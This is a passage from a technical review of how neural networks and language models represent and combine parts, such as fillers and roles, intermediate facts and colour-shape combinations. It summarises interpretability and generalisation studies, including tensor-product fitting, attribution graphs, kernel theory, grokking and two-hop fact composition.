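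To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs from the fit and tested the formula on inputs that contained them. Suppose the list is AMCDQW, and the fit never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. Even if the pairs had unrelated codes, the network could place M, Q and W correctly and guess the order of A, C and D. There are six possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/n!, which is 100 per cent for one pair, 50 per cent for two, 17 per cent for three and 4 per cent for four. Only inputs with several withheld pairs are therefore informative.

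The formula did much better than this for all but one of the 12 combinations of letter task and network design, though some results varied considerably between copies. It also beat the guessing rate for the full stops in all seven language models and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. McCoy and colleagues checked DISCOVER on networks whose codes they already knew. The method worked on withheld pairs when the network used a rule to combine fillers and roles, and failed when each pair had an unrelated code.

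GPT-OSS failed this test only on arithmetic, where the edits had worked very well. Noise might explain the failure, but a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the code is reusable.

These results answer much of the objection, but they show a regularity in the model's vectors, not how the model produces them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network calculates tensor products. Several other schemes for combining fillers and roles are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one the model uses. The researchers also supplied the roles, and the prompts followed fixed templates in which every word was a single token. Nobody has yet shown that one set of roles works for ordinary text on any subject. The withheld pairs were left out of the fit, but they had probably appeared in the language models' training data.

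### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model that joins two facts needs an intermediate result, which is a different kind of part. Lindsey and colleagues looked for one when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their graph of the model's features, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated a group of features that push the model to name a capital. Together, "Texas" and this group led to "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step.

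Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model named the capital of some other state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give an answer that wasn't a capital. These effects are specific, but the method pushed features to a negative multiple of their usual activity, an unnatural state. It also held activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects on other features were bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

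The most convincing test replaced Texas with California. Researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. Claude then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the new intermediate result must have outweighed the shortcut. The later step also evidently uses whatever state it receives, instead of completing a memorised sentence about Dallas. When the replacement wasn't an American state, the researchers sometimes had to activate its features more strongly, so the parts aren't perfectly interchangeable.

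A result from one prompt could depend on a lucky choice of prompt. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuits in another closed model and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but notes that the researchers who found them had interpreted the graphs by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an automated test on 100 such questions, where the middle item was an American state in half and a country in the other half. The test found a group of features for the middle item in 97 cases. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the right answer more likely, including on questions the model had originally got wrong.

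### Computing the middle or skipping it

Claude's shortcut raises the question of how often models compute the intermediate step. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied tasks that a person could do by applying one function, f, and then another, g, so that the answer is g(f(x)) and the intermediate result is f(x). For example, if x is "bogus", f(x) could be its opposite, "authentic", and g(f(x)) the Spanish translation, "auténtico". Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers without naming either step, because naming them might make the model more likely to compute f(x).

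Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see which words the model's activity resembled in each layer. The middle result scores 1 if it ranks first among all possible tokens, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. They took its highest score in any layer. In tasks where the steps could also run in the other order, they counted the alternative middle result too. A high score suggests that the model computes the middle result, and a low score suggests that it goes straight to the answer. They analysed only examples where the model got both steps and the whole task right, so a missing fact couldn't explain a low score.

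In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 82 per cent of the examples were at one extreme or the other. The middle result either reached the top two or never made the top ten. The share was between 77 and 85 per cent in four other models. Which extreme an example fell into depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Example | Middle result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico | Visible in nearly every case |
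| Film's director, then birth year | *Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | Absent in nearly every case |
| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1,022 → 2,044 | Varies widely between cases |

The overall proportion of each route would mean little because it depends on the choice of tasks. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route. The intermediate result often appeared even when the final answer was wrong, and a model can do well without computing it.

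The logit lens finds a middle result only if the model stores it in roughly the same form as an output word, so it may miss results stored differently. Finding a result also doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test that, Khandelwal and Pavlick moved activity between tasks that share their first step. For example, while the model is turning "bogus" into the Spanish for its opposite, we could insert activity from a run in which it turned "excessive" into the German for its opposite. If that activity carries only the middle result, "insufficient", the model should now produce the Spanish for "insufficient".

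For tasks with opposites, the edit lowered the original answer's score by 0.95 on average but raised the expected Spanish word's score by only 0.20. The corresponding German word's score rose by 0.24. The inserted activity therefore carried the middle result, which the model used, but it also carried the German task or its finished answer. Effects were smaller for questions about companies, and in arithmetic the edit seemed to carry over only the final answer. These results are weaker evidence that the network computes with the parts than Claude's "Sacramento" result.

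For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed step that leads from the vector of any input to the vector of its final answer, as if the same step led from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern. They estimated the step from 100 examples and measured how close it came to the right answer's vector on the rest. The better a single step fitted a task, the less sign they found of an intermediate result. The fit accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in that sign across tasks in Llama 3 (r² = 0.65), and for 66 per cent on average across the five models.

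This is a correlation over about a dozen tasks, and nobody changed the geometry to see whether the model would switch routes. Some tasks may also score too high on this measure. Birth years probably have similar vectors, so a step that leads to a typical birth year could score well without picking out the right one. Still, we would expect this pattern if the geometry made the middle result unnecessary. An orderly arrangement for the first step alone, such as from a film to its director, was almost unrelated to the route (r² = 0.02), so there is no sign that it made the model more likely to compose.

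Orderly geometry can therefore help a network compose or let it answer without composing, depending on what the geometry arranges. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, it keeps words and roles separate, and the model uses both. A fixed step from a question to its final answer works more like the map in the path-star task, which replaces a chain of lookups with one judgement. Such a step may be quick and accurate, but a step from films to their directors' birth years doesn't help find the directors' birthplaces. A model that first finds the director could use that result for both. For this reason, Khandelwal and Pavlick expect models that compute the intermediate answer to handle new combinations better, but they didn't test this.

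## When structured representations extend to unseen combinations

A network can have a regular code for words and roles and still make mistakes when a familiar word appears in a new role. McCoy and colleagues found regular codes in nearly every network they examined, but they also cite many studies in which networks handled new combinations badly. In one of these studies, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made errors when it was the object.

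Either the network doesn't build a regular code for the new combination, or it builds one and its later steps can't use it.

### A perfect code that still fails

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied the later steps by assuming the code is already perfect. In their theory, every input consists of components, such as a colour and a shape. They call a code compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. All pairs of different colours are equally similar, so a model can't get the right answer just because two colours resemble each other.

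The theory covers kernel models, which leave the code alone and learn only how to turn it into an output. A kernel model's answer for an input x is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, K is the similarity between two inputs' codes, and training sets the coefficients aᵢ. In other words, the model compares each new input with everything it has seen. Very wide networks, and networks with large starting weights, behave almost like this because their internal codes hardly change during training.

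Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that such a model can only add up values for the components and combinations it met in training. With two components, its answer for a training example is

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the components. The last term belongs to the whole pair, and it lets the model memorise any answer at all. But if the pair is new, no training example shares both of its components, so this term disappears and the model can only add f₁ and f₂.

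Suppose that a model has learned three of the four values in this table:

| | Second part is 1 | Second part is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First part is 1 | 3 | 5 |
| First part is 2 | 4 | ? |

Suppose the pair (1, 1) is worth 3, (1, 2) is worth 5, and (2, 1) is worth 4. Changing the second part from 1 to 2 adds 2, and changing the first part adds 1, so an additive model predicts 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for the missing pair (2, 2). This is correct if the values are the total prices of a drink and a snack. But if the rule is that matching pairs are always worth 3, the right answer is 3, and the model still predicts 6 because the three known values are the same.

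No learner could tell from three examples which rule applies, and the theorem shows that further examples don't help. A model could learn that (3, 3) and (4, 4) are also worth 3, but it has no term for "the parts match" that it could apply to (2, 2).

### Ranking works but matching doesn't

This limit rules out a basic kind of reasoning called transitive equivalence. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Suppose that A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another, and that the model should give a positive score to two items from the same group and a negative score to two items from different groups. Training shows enough pairs to work out the groups but leaves out four: A with C, D with F, A with F, and D with C. The model gets all four right only if

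f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0

f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

Both lines contain the same four values. The first line requires their sum to be positive and the second requires it to be negative, so no choice of values works.

A kernel model can rank items, even though ranking looks like a similar task. If A beats B and B beats C, the model can assign A, B and C the values 3, 2 and 1, and score each pair by subtracting the second item's value from the first's. It then gives A against C a score of 2, although it never saw that pair. As with the map in the path-star task, the model can use positions instead of working through a chain of steps.

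Kernel models also can't learn that two cues mean the same thing. For example, a blue light and a high tone might both mean "judge the shape". If a certain shape appeared in training only with the blue light, the model can't apply what it learned about that shape when the cue is the tone.

### Errors that come from the training data

Even when adding is the right method, a kernel model can add the wrong values, because training tends to spread an answer over all the available terms, including the one for the whole pair. New pairs lack that term, so part of the answer is lost. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

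They calculated the loss for a task in which symbols have hidden values, such as −4 to 4, and the model must add the values of two symbols. For some symbols, training includes every pair that contains them. The model's answer for a new pair is then the correct total multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of symbols with full training and S is the share of the code that represents each single component. (The formula assumes that the hidden values average zero, both overall and among the symbols with full training.) If S is 0.5, the code represents only the two components and m is 1. If S is 0.4, a fifth of the code represents whole pairs. With one fully trained symbol, m is then 0.67, so the model gives 4 instead of 6. With four, m rises to 0.89.

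A network's depth affects S. In very wide networks with random weights, deeper layers represent whole combinations more strongly. In the limit of infinite depth, a network with the ReLU activation function represents only whole combinations, so it is a lookup table even though its input was perfectly compositional.

Training data can also contain a shortcut. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, an input has two features and a cue that determines which feature counts. Let the features be colour and shape, each of which suggests "yes" or "no":

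| Colour suggests | Shape suggests | Answer if colour counts | Answer if shape counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes (withheld) | no | yes |

A kernel model can solve this task in principle, because the training examples pair each cue with each colour and each shape. But in the three training rows, the answer is "yes" two times out of three when colour counts and "no" two times out of three when shape counts. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training examples right from the cue alone and memorise the rest. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for both cues in the withheld row.

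The kernel models got either all or none of the withheld cases right. They succeeded only if their code represented pairs of components strongly enough compared with single components. In an easier version, training included five of the nine feature combinations in the last row. The cue alone then worked for only 56 per cent of the training examples, and a much wider range of codes succeeded. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether compositional codes help generalisation.

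### Deep networks follow the pattern but not the formula

Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested ordinary deep networks, which can change their internal codes during training. They gave pairs of handwritten digits to convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and pairs of small photographs to two other kinds of image network. Each category of digit or object had a hidden role in the addition or cue task.

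The networks' answers for new combinations were close to the sum of values for the parts. In the addition task, the totals were too small by a roughly constant factor, but they improved when training covered more combinations. Placing the two images further apart also helped, and made the convolutional networks represent the digits more separately. In the cue task, all three designs did worse than chance when training left out the whole last row, and better than chance when it included some of that row.

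The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their size. The convolutional networks' internal codes changed considerably during training, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them, and the loss didn't follow the formula. Some simpler networks added perfectly in cases where the theory predicts a leak.

Both tasks can also be solved by adding, so these results don't show that deep networks must fail at transitive matching. Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge that other ways of learning might overcome the limit, and they leave tests on large language models to future work. They proved the narrower point that a perfectly compositional code doesn't guarantee compositional generalisation.

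### More combinations, not just more pictures

Real networks have to learn their codes, and they may need to see a large share of the possible combinations first. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, measured this by training image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in exactly k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, the arrangement looks like this:

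| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | trained | trained | withheld |
| Blue | withheld | trained | trained |
| Green | trained | withheld | trained |

The training set contained many pictures of each combination, which differed in other ways such as position or background. To give the networks the best chance, Uselis and colleagues reported results from the point in training when performance on the withheld combinations was highest.

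With three values and two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent on the withheld ones. These figures are presumably for the harder property in each set of pictures, because accuracy fell by only 3 to 17 per cent for at least one property in every set. For coloured digits, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent.

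That is worse than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The arrangement in the table suggests why. No red shape in training is a triangle, but the only red shape in the test is one. A network that has learned to use colour as a clue to shape will therefore do worse than guessing, as with the cue shortcut.

Showing the networks four times as many pictures of the same combinations didn't solve the problem, and accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower. But this was a hard test of whether more pictures help, because each value appeared in only one combination (k = 1). If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of pictures can show which label refers to the colour and which to the shape. The experiment shows that more pictures can't make up for a complete lack of variety, but it gives little evidence about how much they help when there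 is some variety.

Uselis and colleagues then increased variety in two ways. They raised the number of values while withholding one combination per value and keeping the size of the dataset fixed, and they raised the number of combinations while keeping the number of values fixed. Both helped. They also checked whether a combination's code was close to the sum of one vector for each property, using pictures of all the combinations:

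| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe for each property | Accuracy on new combinations | Is the code a sum of parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | No |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% | Increasingly |
| 75–100% | About 100% | Above 90% in most datasets | Mostly (R² above 0.8) |

In the middle range, the network's activity contained all the information needed to name both properties, but the network still made many errors. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will generalise. An additive code is a better guide, although the extra variety might improve both the code and accuracy without one causing the other.

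### Two combinations are enough for a perfect code

Once a network has an additive code, it needs very little further training. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are then enough to name the properties in every other combination correctly. In the table, red triangle is missing, but we can calculate its vector from three combinations that are present:

red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

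The red and the triangle remain, and everything else cancels. The same method gives blue square and green circle. If each colour and shape appeared in only one combination, such as red square, blue circle and green triangle, no two combinations would share a part, so we couldn't separate colours from shapes.

The proof also assumes that the vectors for different values are independent, apart from one unavoidable overlap between the two sets. Uselis and colleagues point out that this can fail when a property has many values that occupy only a few dimensions, such as twelve months arranged in a ring, which needs only two.

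The proof and the experiments give different data requirements because they cover different tasks. The proof shows that two combinations per value are enough to learn labels for an additive code that already exists. In the experiments, networks had to see more than three-quarters of all combinations to develop such a code from scratch. Real image collections fall far short of that. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never appear in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

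A network pretrained on a large dataset might already have an additive code. Uselis and colleagues tested this with several such networks, including OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. They calculated a vector for each value from two combinations and used these vectors to identify the properties in the others. In every set of pictures, the best model was right more than 90 per cent of the time on at least one property. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but no model was as accurate as the proof implies a perfect code would be. Classifiers trained on the models' activity also kept improving as more combinations were added. Some of the "new" combinations may have been in the models' original training data, so these results could overstate how well the models generalise.

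Naming a colour and a shape is also an easy kind of composition, because each answer depends on only one part. A network that does this perfectly might still be unable to judge whether two objects match.

### Modules that emerge and modules that are built in

Researchers can encourage a network to keep its parts separate instead of relying on varied data. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) did this with random noise in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on only one input. A modular network would use a separate group of units for each input, but a network trained in the ordinary way usually mixes the inputs and separates them again later.

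Qian and colleagues added noise to each unit during training, with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity. When α was 0, all units were equally noisy and the network stayed mixed. When α was 1 or 2, more active units were noisier and four separate modules formed.

To see why, consider how much error the noise adds to the output of a network with one hidden layer:

σ² Σ W² |h|^α

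Here σ is the strength of the noise, W is a weight leading out of a unit, and the sum runs over all such weights. If α is 0, the error depends only on the size of the weights, so mixing does not increase it. If α is above 0, a unit that responds to an irrelevant input adds error through its activity. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs have to cancel out before they reach an output, and noise prevents them from cancelling exactly.

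Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and used the sum itself as a training penalty, with α set to 2 and all layers included. Modules formed again. They were much weaker with tanh and sigmoid activation functions, which level off at high input, and a linear network trained with noise didn't form them. Tanh also usually produced few clusters in the networks trained on many neuroscience tasks.

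Even with the penalty, to learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples that are close together but differ in that input. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples required grows roughly as D × mᴰ, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one input. If m is 10, four inputs need about 40,000 examples. A learner given the structure in advance might need only about 10. By the time modules form, the training data already cover most of the space, so few new combinations remain for the modules to help with.

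In the generalisation experiment, Qian and colleagues therefore built the modules into the network and used only ordinary weight decay instead of the new penalty. Each of two inputs went through its own block of units, and later layers combined the results. They compared this design with a fully connected network of the same size, and with a "bottleneck" network that had the same narrow middle but mixed the inputs in its first hidden layer.

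The task was to learn a bell-shaped function,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

Training used only points where both inputs had the same sign, and the test used points where the signs differed, so it combined familiar values in new pairs. For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the correct output is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The modular network could learn the contribution of 0.5 from pairs of positive numbers and that of −0.5 from pairs of negative numbers, then add the two. Its error on the new pairs was almost the same as on the training pairs, while the other designs did much worse. Each block in the modular network had learned the square of its input, up to a constant and a scale factor. The modular design also did best on functions made from random waves.

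This is good evidence that the right separation helps a network generalise, but Qian and colleagues chose functions that fit the design. Each one adds up separate contributions from the inputs and passes the sum through a final function. They didn't test whether modules that emerged through training would work as well.

Even with built-in modules, about 2 or 3 of every 20 networks in a follow-up test fitted the training points but were badly wrong on the new ones. In a simple version of this failure, the blocks learn x² for positive inputs and −x² for negative ones, and later layers ignore the sign of the sum. This solution is consistent with the training data and works when both inputs have the same sign. But for 0.5 and −0.5, the contributions cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37.

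### A code only for familiar combinations

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network with a compositional code might also fail on new combinations because it may have developed that code only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, which stores word vectors in a table. King − man + woman leads to "queen" because training gradually moved the vector for "queen" into the right place. If the word had been missing from the training text, training couldn't have put its vector there. The other words would still form parallelograms, but the table would have no rule for computing the missing vector.

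This is a thought experiment, which McCoy and colleagues present as a hypothesis for future research. Unlike word2vec, language models compute a code for each sentence instead of looking it up, so they can produce a code for a new combination, though not necessarily a regular one. DISCOVER's success with withheld pairs doesn't show whether codes for new combinations are regular, because those pairs had probably appeared in the models' training data.

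The image network results fit the hypothesis because the codes became additive only when training covered most of the combinations. But Uselis and colleagues measured familiar and new combinations together, so we can't tell whether the codes were irregular only for the new ones.

A more direct test would use a network that has never seen "hedgehog" as an object. Researchers could fit DISCOVER's formula to the network's codes for familiar sentences, use it to calculate the code for "hedgehog" as an object, and insert that code into the network. If the network then answered correctly, it had probably failed before because it hadn't built the right code. If it still failed, even though the same method worked for familiar combinations, the problem would more likely lie in the later steps, as in the kernel theory.

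## Tests of whether language models combine facts they know

A language model that knows who directed *Jaws* and when Steven Spielberg was born has the facts needed to answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" Spielberg, whom the question doesn't name, is called the bridge entity. Models often get both single facts right but the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues (2022) named this the compositionality gap and measured how often a model knows all the facts behind a question but fails to combine them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) describe the gap as considerable in a range of models and note that it didn't shrink as models grew.

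### Shortcuts and written reasoning

A right answer is evidence of composition only if the model had no easier way to get it. If many web pages mention *Jaws* and 1946 together, a model can link the two directly, much as the vision models linked horses to grass. The question can also contain the name of the bridge, as "the founder of the Walt Disney Company" does. And a model can guess from the last relation alone. If a question asks for someone's native language, "English" will often be right.

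*ImplicitHop* describes a test that removes many of these shortcuts. The test uses chains of facts about well-known entities from Wikidata, a public database, with 30 relations that have only one value, such as "director" or "birth year". It excludes any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours, or in which an entity's name contains the name of a later one. There are 200 chains of each length, from one fact to six. Some shortcuts may remain, because two entities can appear together in text without being linked in Wikidata. These would raise the scores, so low scores are more trustworthy than high ones.

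A model may also fail because it lacks one of the facts. The designers therefore asked each model about every fact separately, and when they tested its memory, they used only chains in which it had got every fact right.

They also stopped the models from writing out their reasoning. Once a model has written "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg", it only has to recall one more fact, about Spielberg. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, describes this as turning reasoning over stored knowledge into the easier task of reasoning over text. Writing out the steps works better when only the answer matters, but it is different from joining facts inside the network, an ability that matters when knowledge changes. For example, a model may learn that somebody has become president and already know whom that person married, yet still fail to name the president's spouse.

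### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* covers 15 open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and gives detailed results for three of them, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. From memory alone, these three combined two facts correctly 37 to 64 per cent of the time, but they were right at most 12 per cent of the time on chains of four or more facts.

Accuracy drops more steeply than it would if every join between two facts were equally likely to fail. If each join worked 64 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a model would get a chain of four facts, with three joins, right 26 per cent of the time (0.64³). Even the best model was right less than half that often.

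The designers then put the facts in the prompt, with invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They also mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the models had to follow the right chain from its start. All three models were now right every time with two facts and at least 94 per cent of the time with three. But Kimi's accuracy fell from 99 per cent with three facts to 81 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 29 per cent with six. With six facts, the other two models did no better than picking one of the 17 final answers at random, which would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

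With real names in the prompt, the models could use both the prompt and their memory, and their accuracy with six facts rose to between 36 and 71 per cent. With memory alone, accuracy on chains of this length was 2 to 6 per cent. The models may have used remembered facts to check those in the prompt, but familiar names may also just be easier to keep apart than invented ones.

### Why a random graph is harder than a chain

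In another test, the prompt listed the links of a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes with two-letter labels and an average of three links each. The same three models could name a neighbour of a given node 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a node exactly two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, about 14 per cent of the nodes are two links from any given node, so the lowest score is below chance. For nodes three links away, the models scored 12 to 24 per cent, and chance is about a quarter.

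So a model can combine two facts from its prompt perfectly in one test and fail at two links in another. *ImplicitHop* doesn't isolate the cause, but the tasks differ in several ways. A question about a Wikidata chain names the relation for every step, and each relation has one value. The model can look for the statement about a film's director, then the statement about that person's birth year, without choosing between routes. Links in the random graph have no names and work in both directions, so the node the model needs may be on either side of the dash in an entry such as "AB-CD". Each neighbour leads to several further nodes, and the question doesn't indicate which to follow.

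The model must also rule out nodes that have a shorter route. If AB links to CD and EF, and CD also links to EF, then EF is the wrong answer to a question about nodes two links from AB. This can't be the main difficulty, because the models did much worse than a person who followed two links at random, who would end up back at the start about a third of the time and reach a correct node about 65 per cent of the time. The models seem to have trouble taking a second step at all when the question doesn't say which link to follow.

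Stating a relation in the prompt doesn't help a model that hasn't learned to follow it. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of text, and tested them before any training in conversation or reasoning. One prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of that, although they could repeat a directly stated birth year at least 99 per cent of the time.

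Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50 per cent. A model that followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would get about the same score. These transformers lost most of their advantage when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements.

The whole prompt was seven short sentences, so neither its length nor a shortage of memory can explain the failure. Allen-Zhu blames the training data and recommends including examples of reasoning over a prompt from early in training. He didn't trace the failure inside the models, but he points to a related experiment. In it, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow several links because its training data contained multi-link problems throughout, so size is not the barrier. The three models in *ImplicitHop* that scored 100 per cent with two facts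 were much larger, and their later training may also have included the kind of examples missing from the training of Allen-Zhu's models.

### Facts that never took part in a combination

Nobody can check all of a large language model's training data, so researchers also study two-hop questions in small networks trained on invented facts. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 of the relations and linked each one to a randomly chosen entity, which produced 40,000 facts. They trained a transformer on all of these facts and on many two-hop examples built from only 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent, which we can call isolated facts, did not appear in any two-hop training example.

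The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had got at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations right, even though each fact in them had appeared in other two-hop examples. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps the network got nearly all of them right, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. But after 2 million steps, its accuracy was still zero on questions that combined facts it had seen only on their own, never in two-hop examples.

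To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues read the network's layers with the logit lens and replaced parts of its activity with activity from a run on a slightly different question. In the fully trained network, the lower layers find the bridge by layer 5 of 8, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. The bridge was already visible in layer 5 before grokking, but replacing it hardly affected the answer. At that stage, the network was probably answering most training questions from a memorised list, without using the bridge it had computed.

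The network may have eventually switched from memorising to composing because composing requires less storage. In one run, training included 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for every fact available for combination. A network that memorises them stores 313,600 items, including the 40,000 single facts, while one that composes needs at most two copies of those facts. Training included weight decay, which favours solutions that need less storage, and stronger weight decay sped up the switch. More two-hop examples per fact also sped it up. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7 per cent on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities and facts at the same ratio made no difference.

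The need for two copies also explains why the network fails to combine facts that appeared only in isolation during training. Suppose that Ben is Ada's landlord and Cora is Ben's employer. The network can name Ben's employer by looking up that fact in its lower layers. To name the employer of Ada's landlord, it uses the lower layers to find Ben and then has to look up Ben's employer in the upper layers. If training never used that fact as the second part of a combination, the upper layers have no copy of it, and the network can't use the copy in the lower layers because they have already run.

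Wang and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained a network to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, a task in which it can look up each fact without the other. After long training, the network could also compare entities whose values it had learned only as isolated facts, because its lower layers looked up both values at the same time.

### The second fact is the weak point

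Wang and colleagues' test questions combined either two isolated facts or none. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used almost the same data but also tested mixed pairs. They compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with a looped one, which runs the same four layers twice:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
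| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | Learned after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Used in combinations | Improved later still | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Isolated | About chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | About chance | 84% |

An isolated fact can therefore come first in a combination but not second, at least in an ordinary transformer. To use it first, the network must have the same internal code for Ben whichever fact leads to him. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the code for the bridge with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, the replacement usually made the network answer wrongly. Later the network still answered correctly, first with codes from facts used in combinations and then with codes from isolated facts. Accuracy on the matching test questions rose at about the same times.

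Zhang and colleagues also looked at what the upper layers learn from a single fact. The network has already found the answer by layer 5, and the later layers only have to turn it into an output. A fixed linear formula could predict the final layer's activity from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. So training on "Ben's employer is Cora" teaches the upper layers to output "Cora" once they receive it, but not to find Cora starting from Ben, which explains why no second copy of the fact forms there.

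If this is right, giving the upper layers that practice should solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained these layers further on the isolated facts, using the network's internal codes for the entity and the relation as input instead of words. This training contained no two-hop questions, yet accuracy improved substantially on the pairs that had failed. The looped transformer avoids the extra training because the layers that store Ben's employer run again after the network has identified Ben. It did well on sentences based on real Wikidata facts, though its accuracy dropped to 79 per cent when the second fact was isolated and to 66 per cent when both were.

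### New facts and misleading scores

Reusing layers doesn't guarantee that a network can combine every fact it learns. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks that reuse their layers and had already gone through grokking. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first part of a combination. When the new fact came second, they found the right bridge but not the answer. To use the new facts reliably in both positions, they needed either another long period of grokking or many more examples that combined these facts.

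This seems to conflict with the looped transformer's 97 per cent. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' isolated facts were in the training data from the beginning, whereas He and colleagues added theirs after the network had settled into its final form. For language models, adding facts late is the more practical case, since people want to update a finished model without retraining it on every possible combination.

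He and colleagues also found that grokking isn't essential. When training included combinations with the isolated facts in both positions, a network developed the same internal route through the bridge within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million for one that had to grok. When they added only combinations in which the isolated facts came second, they got what they call fake grokking. The network's test scores rose late in training, as in real grokking, but the bridge didn't appear in its middle layers. The network could memorise new facts later but couldn't combine them with old ones. The original test didn't reveal this, so even a test on withheld combinations can overstate what a network has learned.

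### Predicting every word

The networks described so far learned to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every word of its training text. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They created two separate sets of 500 entities that shared 50 relations. Training included all 10,000 single facts from both sets, but two-hop sentences from only one. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other set. An ordinary transformer, a looped one and an earlier improved design each answered at most 1.2 per cent of the questions correctly, whether they had learned to predict only answers or every word.

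The plain loop may have failed here because it had fewer practice examples per fact. Zhang and Chen used two two-hop sentences for each fact in the practice set, and four in a further test, while Zhang and colleagues used about seven. Zhang and Chen note that other researchers' looped networks also succeeded with more examples per fact.

They designed a family of looped networks, called Baton, that passes the bridge on as a token embedding, the vector with which a word enters the network. After the first pass, the network has a probability for each possible bridge. It then builds the vector

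c = Σ q(v) W(v)

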